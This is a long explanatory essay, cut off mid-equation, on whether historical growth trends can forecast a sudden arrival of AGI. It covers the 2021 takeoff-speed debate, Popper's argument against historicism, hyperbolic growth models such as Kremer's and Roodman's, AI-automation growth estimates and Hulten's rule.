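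He explains the method with a random computer-generated sentence: "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home." Even if you know only that Alice is a real person with a home in the United States, you can give the sentence less than a 10% chance of being true and bet at ten to one against it with people who know no more than you do. If you learn that she loves Halloween, you raise the estimate a little. If she runs a haunted house every year, you raise it a lot, and if you visit and see the skeleton, you are practically certain. The way to learn about Alice is to study her rather than her neighbours Bob and Carol, but until you have done that, the neighbours are a good reason to start with a low estimate.

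A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If some technical detail is ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, learning it changes the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A detail that is a hundred times as common would raise the chance to 84%. So someone with strong enough technical evidence can start from Shah's low estimate and still conclude that a jump is likely. Shah's position on AI in 2021 was that he had started at about 5% and hadn't seen a detail that should move him far.

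Shah also questioned whether ships and algorithms are independent. If newly discovered facts hardly ever have an immediate impact in a great many fields, one can treat each field as separate and learn nothing about the next, or suspect a common cause that nobody has identified yet and expect it to apply to AI too. Bensinger had himself suggested that the world may simply be hard to understand and exploit, which would limit breakthroughs in both shipbuilding and AI. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, gave that explanation some weight and added competition among innovators as a second possible cause. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about studies of bridges. The comparison doesn't require bridges to resemble AI in structure. People try hard to improve both, and one can ask how often somebody who tries hard finds a way to leap ahead.

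A small calculation shows how much such a hidden cause could matter. Suppose there are two possible kinds of world, equally likely at first. In a smooth world 2% of technologies make a sudden jump, and in a jumpy world 20% do, so the next technology has an 11% chance of jumping. We then examine 20 past technologies and find that exactly one jumped. The probability of this result is about 27% in the smooth world and 6% in the jumpy one, so the smooth world is now about 83% likely. The history of unrelated technologies has therefore lowered the next technology's chance of jumping from 11% to about 5%. This effect is much smaller than that of a good technical detail, and it disappears if the next technology has nothing in common with the earlier ones.

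Bensinger agreed that an argument from an unknown common cause is valid, but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden arrival of AGI seem crazy. He could understand somebody who gave it a 25% chance and thought Yudkowsky overconfident, but not how the efficiency of AI research as a market could lower the figure to 5%. Even a perfectly efficient market, he argued, can fail to reflect a physical fact that nobody has discovered.

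### What else history might be good for

Ngo thought Bensinger was underrating history. He was fairly persuaded that facts about physics have little to do with facts about intelligence, although there could be deep similarities, as the laws of statistics apply in many fields. But he thought past inventions are also evidence about inventors and forecasters. If great leaps of insight are rare, and one route to AGI needs such a leap while another doesn't, researchers will more likely arrive by the route that doesn't. And if people usually exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies, forecasters may be doing the same with AGI.

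Bensinger replied with the same example of the nuclear bomb. If there is an easy route to building one and a hard route that requires great insight, the rarity of insight is a reason to expect the easy route. But nobody can calculate the size of the explosion from how rare insight is, and knowing that people overrated the first steam engines and telescopes doesn't help much either. He thought someone in 1800 would do better with rough physical calculations than by trying to decide which way each of several biases skewed their estimate.

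Shah agreed with this reply, but it answers Ngo only on how powerful the weapon would be. Anyone who wants to know which route the engineers will take and how long they will need still has good reason to study how earlier engineers made discoveries.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had the more practical worry that the same reasoning would apply to many startups. Founders constantly claim that they are about to transform an industry, and their claims often sound plausible and depend on physical facts that outsiders don't know. He asked why, if ignorance of the facts is enough to justify giving a sudden jump in AI more than a 5% chance, it wouldn't justify the same for all of these companies. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who has made a great deal of money but has also backed many ambitious companies that work with physical materials. As far as Karnofsky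 knew, none of those companies had come close to its original vision.

The only answer he could construct for the other side was that general intelligence is different. Bensinger had earlier given some support for that answer: humans have already taken over the world through general intelligence, and nobody has done so through a beverage, so one may take the idea more seriously for an AI than for a coffee company. This is a reason to expect AGI to be powerful eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect the *first* AGI to be powerful or to appear without useful predecessors.

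### Is AGI a new kind of thing?

Shah thought most of the disagreement depended on whether AGI involves anything comparable to totally new physics. Nobody would have expected something special to happen when an ordinary bomb first became large enough to demolish a football stadium, or when a bridge first exceeded ten metres. People had reason to expect something special from nuclear bombs because the energy came from a different source. He couldn't see why the human brain should be a different sort of thing from an image-recognition network, so he guessed AGI would be ordinary AI on a larger scale.

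Bensinger uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can generalise as humans do. Humans can do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither field existed in the environment where their brains evolved, and something about their brains makes this possible. He denies that his argument relies on mysterious new physics. He thinks the success rate of all past technologies is irrelevant once a forecaster knows that engineers are building something like a new human. He compares a forecaster who still relies on that rate to a customer in a bookshop who worries that it might not have her book because most shops don't sell books.

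Christiano asked why chimpanzees and present-day AI weren't in that bookshop too. He thought they differed from humans and AGI in degree, and that ordinary progress would close the gap. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was one of the main differences between the two sides. Christiano believed researchers already had nearly all the fundamental insights and mainly needed to scale them up, while Yudkowsky believed large insights were still missing and that progress would be fast once somebody found them.

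Each side therefore relies on the method it distrusts. Christiano can extend the record of AI progress to AGI only if AGI continues the same kind of progress, which is a technical judgement. Yudkowsky puts AGI in a small reference class with natural selection and the human mind, but concedes that these cases are too different, and the data too scarce, for a proper outside view.

Yudkowsky also complained that he couldn't tell when believers in gradual progress would apply their principle. He had heard that Steve Jobs searched for a successor 90% as good as himself and never found one. If Jobs couldn't find a near equal among billions of people with nearly identical brains, Yudkowsky asked, why should the best AI project have close rivals? He compared the principle to a coin that always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when you find out which occasions are Heady partly by looking at the coin.

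Christiano replied that he expects future progress in a field to resemble past progress in the same field, and that how much people differ in ability is a separate subject. Carl Shulman thought the Jobs case was what ordinary statistics would predict, since it is extremely rare for one person to be near the top in several partly unrelated traits. Based on similar data on companies and inventions, he expects the makers of new technology to stay months, or at most a few years, ahead of their followers. The story about Jobs was also second-hand, and Ngo pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy.

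### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's example of a new technology is the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. He knows of no good record of people using long trends in travel or industry to predict such surprises in advance, though anyone who knows the outcome can present the aeroplane as the natural climax of one. He makes an exception for events that correspond to a known level on a steady graph, provided that the level isn't far away compared with the length of the graph. A chip with twice as many transistors would qualify, but the aeroplane would not have, because nobody in 1900 knew what level of GDP corresponded to it.

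Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that new technologies do appear, but first as poor prototypes. The first flight, in December 1903, lasted twelve seconds, and it took decades of investment before aircraft changed how most people travelled. Christiano's argument for smooth progress applies to the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to lower, but not to height flown, so it is consistent with flight itself arriving suddenly.

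The two sides also match the story to AI differently, and no fact about aviation can show which match is right. Yudkowsky compares the first flight to the first AGI, and the AI of 2021 to trains and carriages. Christiano, as Cotra describes him, thinks AI's first flight had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. That would put the AI of 2021 in the decades of investment that come before the large effects.

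Cotra then asked why AGI should appear so abruptly if humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, as Yudkowsky seemed to allow. Yudkowsky answered that the Flyer didn't need a new kind of steel to be unforeseeable. This also affects Shah's point about new physics, because engineers can combine familiar materials into a machine that does something no earlier machine did. Shah could therefore be right that AGI needs no new ingredients and still be wrong that it will arrive smoothly.

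Bensinger expected the first AGI to be poor compared with later ones. But he said Christiano's argument also requires the first AGI to be unimpressive compared with the AI systems just before it, and Bensinger knew of no general law that would make this true.

Another reader compared the first steam engine with the first nuclear bomb. Thomas Savery built his engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient such engines could be, so early engineers had to improve their engines by trial and error. The physicists who built the bomb already had the theory and could calculate how much energy their material might release. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima split less than 2% of its uranium, so the reader was wrong to conclude that the first bombs were close to the physical optimum. Early steam engines were about as inefficient, turning roughly 1% of their fuel's energy into work,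 but they pumped water out of mines, while the bomb destroyed a city. Cotra's rule that first versions are poor holds for both, but it would have been almost no help in predicting their effects.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made an older argument against predicting discoveries. He was attacking what he called historicism, the view that one can discover laws of historical development and use them to prophesy what comes next. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book, Popper had his main arguments by 1935 but thought they only made historicism look like a poor method. He later believed he had refuted it by logic alone. As Mises Wire summarizes the refutation, the growth of knowledge influences history, and no rational method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody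 can predict the future course of history.

Popper defends the middle step by arguing that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Anyone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example of this that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within the next ten years. Her companion asks what a wheel is. She describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that she has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

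This is a very good argument about question (a), the mechanism, but it leaves open (b), the date, and (c), the size and suddenness of the effect. The woman could instead have made a useful forecast without inventing anything, by predicting that within a thousand years people would find a way for one ox to move a load that took ten in her day. MacIntyre allows for such forecasts. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a student outline of the book, lists new concepts and the future of natural science among the things he considers unpredictable, but statistical regularities among the predictable ones. For example, a patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in any of them.

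Popper's conclusion about the whole of history is therefore too strong. A forecaster can predict some effects of new knowledge without already having that knowledge. The growth of knowledge also has causes that a forecaster may be able to predict, such as the number of scientists and the quality of their instruments.

His argument is a problem for Yudkowsky as well as for Hanson. If nobody has discovered the mechanism of AGI, nobody can reason from it yet. A technical forecaster can use only what people already know about existing AI systems, computation and brains. This is why Bensinger puts so much weight on humans, who are a working example of general intelligence even if nobody fully understands how they work.

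Popper had other objections that apply more directly to trend extrapolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which are facts about a particular period and can reverse when the conditions behind them change. He accepted that trends are useful to know about but thought scientists had to explain a trend before they could base a prediction on it. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and he thought modern society was none of these.

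Farnam Street quotes a passage in which Popper warns against predicting from a single unique process. However carefully someone watches one caterpillar, he says, they won't foresee that it will turn into a butterfly. World output is also a single series. Someone who had watched other caterpillars develop could predict the butterfly, and both Hanson and Christiano can be read as looking for comparable cases. Hanson divides the series into several growth modes, and Christiano turns to the histories of other technologies. Neither can be sure that his cases are similar enough to the one he wants to predict.

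### The Sun as a counterexample

An aggregate can sometimes reveal that an unknown mechanism exists. For example, the Sun's total output of light and heat, which sums over everything that happens inside the Sun, showed that something was missing from physics decades before anyone knew about nuclear fusion.

Physicists first made good measurements of the strength of sunlight in the 1830s. Together with the distance to the Sun, these imply a total output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, in modern figures. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, and a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules when it burns. A Sun made entirely of coal would therefore last

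(2 × 10³⁰ × 3 × 10⁷) ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 5,000 years. Even this is generous, because coal needs oxygen to burn. If the oxygen has to come out of the Sun's mass too, the fire lasts only about 1,500 years.

The best alternative in the nineteenth century was gravity. If the Sun slowly shrinks, its matter heats up as it falls inward, which could keep the Sun shining for tens of millions of years. But many geologists thought the Earth's rocks had taken hundreds of millions of years to form, longer than gravity could have powered the Sun. The geologists turned out to be right. The Sun runs on fusion, which can power it for about ten billion years.

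Someone in 1870 who knew nothing about atomic nuclei could even have estimated how much energy the unknown source had to supply. To shine at its present rate for 300 million years, the Sun must release about 1.8 × 10¹² joules for every kilogram of its mass, about 60,000 times as much as burning a kilogram of coal releases.

The inference works because energy is conserved. The Sun can't give off more energy than its sources release, so each known source can keep it shining for only a limited time. If all the known sources together couldn't have kept it shining for its whole age, there must be another one. Astronomers found Neptune by similar reasoning. Uranus deviated slightly from the path that Newton's laws and the known planets implied. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to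 be. In both cases people knew exactly how much the known causes could account for, and they measured something that exceeded it.

Economists also have a remainder, total factor productivity, but they have no comparable limit. Nobody knows the maximum an economy could produce with its existing technologies, so an unexpected rise in productivity cannot rule out every familiar explanation. Some physical quantities within the economy do have limits. If the people of an island ate far more food than its farms, fishing boats and imports could supply, an observer could safely conclude that they had another source. But GDP adds up market values, which are not conserved.

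Even a better economic law wouldn't reveal a technology that nobody has invented, because such a technology contributes nothing to this year's output. Fusion, by contrast, was already powering the Sun before anyone discovered it, and Neptune was already pulling on Uranus. An economist who knew exactly the most that known technologies could produce might detect a secret machine already in use, but not one that will be built in twenty years.

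The physicist of 1870 could have known from the Sun that nature contained a far more concentrated fuel than coal, but not whether people could ever use it on Earth or how quickly it could release its energy. The Sun gives off several thousand times less heat per kilogram than a human body, so nothing about its output suggested that its source of energy could be used in a bomb.

One reader of the 2021 discussions suggested that humans are to AGI what the Sun was to nuclear weapons. Christiano sees humans as a larger version of something familiar, as a physicist might once have seen the Sun as a very large fire, while Yudkowsky sees them as evidence of something else. But, as the reader noted, anyone could prove by arithmetic that the Sun was not a large fire. Proving the same sort of thing about the brain would require knowing the most that existing kinds of AI could ever do with a given amount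 of computing, then showing that humans do more. Nobody in the debate knew that limit. Forecasters have estimated how much computing a brain does, but that is a guess at how much might be enough for AGI and doesn't limit what existing methods could achieve.

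## The case for combining growth data with an assumed mechanism

Adams and Le Verrier could work out Neptune's position only because they already had Newton's laws. Some economists and AI researchers use growth data in a similar way. They assume a mechanism, write it as an equation, and estimate its strength from the growth record.

Growth data can also count against a proposed mechanism. Some growth models from around 1990 implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity was growing no faster. The simplest version of those models is therefore wrong, but a version in which each new idea takes more work than the last can still fit the data.

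### People, ideas and output

These researchers most often assume that the mechanism is a loop. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* describes it as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas". The economist Michael Kremer turned this loop into a model in 1993.

Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but everybody can use the idea of a plough, so one discovery can raise output everywhere. Twice as many people will then improve technology twice as fast:

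growth rate of technology = g × population

Like DeLong, he assumed that before modern times better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Land was scarce, so each extra farmer added less output than the one before. If land earns a third of all income, for example, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people at the old standard of living. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, at 3g × population. A population of 200 million therefore grows twice as fast, in percentage terms, as one of 100 million.

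Kremer had other evidence that didn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By the time European ships arrived, the regions with the most people also had the most advanced technology. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, and everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

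### Why the curve reaches infinity

The same loop can be written for output Y instead of population, with a number b for the strength of the feedback:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^b. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If b is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, as in Kremer's model. Any b above 0 produces hyperbolic growth. To see why, move the Y terms to one side and integrate, starting from today's output Y₀:

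Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − a × b × t

As Y grows, Y^(−b) shrinks, and it would reach zero only if Y were infinite. But the right-hand side falls at a steady pace and reaches zero at an ordinary date:

t = 1 ÷ (a × b × Y₀^b) = 1 ÷ (b × current growth rate)

With growth of 3% a year and b = 0.5, this is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years. The first doubling takes about 20 years, the second 14 and the third 10. Each takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 67 years. The total is 33 years if b is 1 and 333 years if b is 0.1.

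In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to 2,000 years of world population. They calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they chose partly as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Richer families were having fewer children, so the loop no longer held at the step from more output to more people.

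### Roodman's alternative histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a version of the equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times the $400 a year that Angus Maddison thought a person needed for bare subsistence. It ends at $73.6 trillion.

Most earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve and treated the gaps between the curve and the data as errors. But if a plague kills a third of the population, there are fewer people left to have ideas, and growth may be slower for generations. Roodman therefore added a random shock at every moment and let it affect everything that came after. Informally, his model is

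growth rate = s × Y^b + constant + random shock

where s is a fixed number like a in the earlier equation. In the technical paper, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), his preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

Roodman used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories. Of twenty that start in 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC, while others still haven't exploded by AD 5000. The median explosion date from that starting point is 1527. When he starts from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043, while standard extrapolations put it at about 3% or less.

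Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, under the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That probability applies only if the equation holds forever, and he thinks it must stop working before output becomes infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then crashed.

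He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were surprisingly high too. The last four figures, all since 1990, were surprisingly low. So the model underestimates the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth.

The recent error has a large effect on the forecast. If b is 0.55 and the explosion is 28 years away, output in 2019 should have been growing by 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. It had taken 19 years to double, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. If we start from that rate, keep the same b and ignore shocks, the explosion moves from 2047 to about 2069.

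### The ancient data and the slowdown

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The archaeological datasets he considered most reliable were at least weakly in tension with a hyperbolic trend. He thinks the data are at least as consistent with a one-off transition, in which growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution without continuing any older pattern.

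An error in one ancient figure is enough to remove the acceleration. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rises from 0.038% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

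Christiano accepted in his reply that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are extremely noisy. He thought discarding them should make everyone less certain, but would remove only about a third of the relevant evidence. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data, and he argued that a few constant growth rates fit those centuries terribly. Gradual acceleration also seemed simpler to him because it needs fewer adjustable numbers. This is a fair point against a model with abrupt jumps, but a single three-hundred-year transition would also look like steady acceleration while it lasted. Karnofsky's best guess is that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

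Garfinkel concentrated on the claim that the economy's growth rate is proportional to its size (b = 1). Roodman's value of b = 0.55 is a weaker claim and harder to refute with noisy ancient data, but it still implies an explosion.

The slowdown since the 1960s is harder to explain by bad records. Scott Alexander's *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) plots how long world output took to double. The doubling time fell along an almost straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but the trend broke around 1960. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, using Roodman's data, shows that the doubling that ended in 1913 took 33 years and the one that ended in 1977 took 15, but the next two took 23 and 19.

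Extending the curve alone can't show whether this is a pause or the end of the acceleration. The loop at least suggests a reason for it, because if extra output no longer leads to extra people, it no longer leads to extra inventors in the same way, and growth should stop accelerating. Demographers can check this from birth rates, without using GDP. But the explanation is incomplete. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly steady 1.7%. To keep the loop, an economist has to add that a rising share of Americans went into research.

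### Measuring the return to research

To study that part of the loop, economists use an equation for the production of ideas, which goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort and A is the current level of technology. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

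Suppose technology has grown at a steady rate for decades. The right-hand side must then have stayed constant, so R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. It follows that

λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

This ratio is the return to research. If it is 0.5, increasing research effort by 10% eventually raises the level of technology by about 5%. Economists can estimate the ratio from two growth rates without knowing how researchers come up with ideas.

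The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has doubled about every two years, or grown by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort has grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a return of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply a return of only about 0.32. To estimate the return to AI research, a forecaster has to decide whether it will be more like chip research or more like research in general, and can't determine this from either curve.

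Falling research productivity doesn't rule out accelerating growth. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work, as long as effort grows fast enough. More people can work in parallel and share methods and results instead of repeating each other's work.

### Replacing workers with AI

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines how growth in such models would change if AI could do people's jobs. It defines explosive growth as output rising to at least 30% above its previous maximum within a year, about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries.

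Their main argument quantifies a point Hanson had also made, that the supply of human workers limits growth until machines can replace them. Suppose capital earns 35% of income and the return to research is 0.32. If investors double both the capital stock and the resources that go into research, the extra capital multiplies output by 2^0.35, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by 2^0.32. Together they raise output by a factor of 2^0.67, or about 1.6. Because output less than doubles, it can't pay for another doubling of capital and research as easily, and growth slows unless something else sustains it.

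If AI can do all the work, and investors can buy more of it just as they buy other machines, then doubling everything doubles output directly, and the extra research multiplies it by another 2^0.32. Output rises by a factor of about 2.5, which is more than enough to fund the next doubling, so growth becomes hyperbolic. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find that this happens even if doubling all the machines directly multiplies output by only 2^0.68. The same estimate of research returns that fits steady growth with human workers therefore predicts explosive growth without them.

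They also consider an economy in which technology doesn't improve. They take an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second and find that hardware with this capacity cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If software could make that hardware as productive as an average American worker, and people invested 20% of their income, the economy in the model would grow by more than 30% a year. This ignores wear and tear. If hardware lost 30% of its value every year, people would have to invest about 40% of their income to get the same growth, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and a welding robot cost around $100,000.

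Physical work could also be a bottleneck. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy models AI gradually automating cognitive tasks, including research, so that each stage of automation helps bring about the next. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020 and asks how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of this work to AI that could automate all of it. But cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs such as bricks, and in his model an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same.

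Growth can still be explosive before it reaches a limit of this kind. If output rises fourfold in five years and then stops, it has grown by 32% a year until that point. Erdil and Besiroglu answer several objections this way, since those objections show that something will eventually hold growth back but not how soon. They take regulation more seriously, though they think it would need lasting global coordination to work. They put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn that they are extending their models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

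### AI that improves AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same method to a narrower loop, in which AI systems help researchers build better AI systems. They ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. In their main model, it does so if the product of three numbers is above 1:

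return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms

The return to research is again estimated from growth rates. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same level of ability, which means algorithms have become about three times as efficient annually. Staff and chips have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

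They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has properly measured the remaining number, the productivity gain per point. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors estimate it roughly from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, and the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. The authors suspect that the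 engineers exaggerated, but also think the gain per point is rising.

The result could easily change. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, so the acceleration would already have begun. The capability scores are some evidence against the tenfold estimate. Progress that fast should add about 15 points a year by itself, but Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, even with more computing power. If research effort has grown more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the researchers describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

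An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training an AI consists of two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. However much it improves that step, the total cost can fall by no more than half. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that AI agents will do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as in writing better prompts, and worse in the first large stage of training, where testing a change is expensive. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the related possibility that extra AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. It tries to estimate how well labour can replace that computing power, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the results were inconclusive.

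Feedback between fields could have the opposite effect. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how AI might speed up other technology as well as its own development. Cunningham and colleagues use a theory by the same four economists to add up such effects. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 0.6% and yearly hardware progress by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in hardware raises yearly hardware progress by 0.6% and yearly software progress by 0.5%. Neither field can keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, which is enough for them to keep accelerating together.

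GDP might show none of this for some time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* points out that any claim of this kind has to specify which quantity's growth accelerates. In one of the models by Cunningham and colleagues, AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not much better at other work, so AI research accelerates while the rest of the economy carries on almost as before.

### When the causes of a trend change

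All these forecasters estimate numbers from research done by people and assume that the numbers will still hold when AI does the research. The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 that such an assumption can fail because a change in policy can change the behaviour that produced the data. In the 1950s and 1960s, years with higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment, and some economists thought a government could accept a bit more inflation to create jobs. But workers and employers had set wages expecting fairly stable prices. When inflation stayed high, they came to expect it, workers asked for higher wages, and the old relationship broke down.

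Lucas's remedy was to build models from things the new policy would not change, such as people's preferences. Roodman acknowledges a similar problem in his simulations, where the amounts of labour and capital vary but people never adjust how they use resources when those run short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a version of the problem for technology in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking whether chips would keep improving at the usual pace if their designers thought a million times faster.

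If chip designers thought a million times faster, extending the curve would still give a doubling in the number of transistors on a chip every two years. This is hard to believe, since the designers would get through two years of thinking in about a minute. If we instead put a millionfold increase in research effort into the idea-production equation, with λ = 1 and a return of 5, the first doubling takes about a minute and there are about 80 doublings in the first year. That is impossible with anything like present chips, because after fewer than 20 doublings each transistor would have to be smaller than an atom. But if we assume that half of the usual two years goes on thinking and the other half on building equipment and waiting for test results, the faster designers would still need a year for each doubling.

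We can't determine which answer is closest from fifty years of chip data, because human designers thought at about the same speed the whole time. We need to know how long the tests take and how much a designer could achieve without them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring something similar for AI research by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. They note that this would be expensive, and that it would be cheaper for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff or twice the computers.

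Growth data combined with an assumed mechanism can therefore support conditional forecasts. If $15,000 of hardware can do an average worker's job, including the physical part, output can probably grow by 30% a year. If AI can do only the thinking, output may rise about fourfold, after which further growth would require new machines and buildings. Economists have reasonable evidence that these outcomes would follow from the conditions, although less than the precision of their estimates suggests. They have to rely on brain research, tests of AI systems or their own guesses about future software to judge whether and when AI will meet either condition.

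## Whether past inventions showed up in GDP before or after they arrived

Forecasters can learn about a technology from GDP only if the technology changes GDP. Large inventions eventually do, but whether this helps forecasters depends on when the change starts and whether anyone could distinguish it from other changes in GDP. Economic historians have measured these effects for steam engines, electric power and computers, and economists have begun to measure them for AI.

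### How one industry's progress adds to the total

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule about how progress in one industry affects the productivity of the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, describe it as a cornerstone of growth accounting:

gain in total factor productivity = sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's productivity gain

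The gains are measured as changes in natural logarithms, so a doubling of productivity counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. If an industry with sales of 0.1% of GDP doubles its productivity, the whole economy gains 0.001 × 0.69, or about 0.07%. In an economy the size of America's, that is roughly $21 billion a year, which is too little to notice in the growth rate.

The rule uses sales because they measure the value of all the inputs an industry uses. A steelmaker with sales of $100 million that learns to make the same steel with 1% less of each input frees about $1 million worth of labour, ore and electricity for other firms. The proof assumes efficient markets, in which prices reflect costs.

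A technology that hasn't been invented has no sales, so its share of GDP is zero, however powerful it later becomes. GDP does include the wages of people trying to invent it, but employers pay those wages whether or not the attempt will succeed.

Hulten's rule is exact only for very small changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi point out that Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales equal to about 4% of American GDP, so under the rule the same loss of productivity in either would do equal harm. But Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere, while most factories and hospitals can't do without electricity. Under the rule, the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23%. When Baqaee and Farhi allow for the rising share of spending that went to oil, they get 0.61%.

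The rule can be much further out for a great invention. Take a simple economy in which workers can move freely between industries, and suppose an industry with 0.1% of sales becomes a thousand times as productive. Total output is then multiplied by

(0.999 + 0.001 × 1000^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

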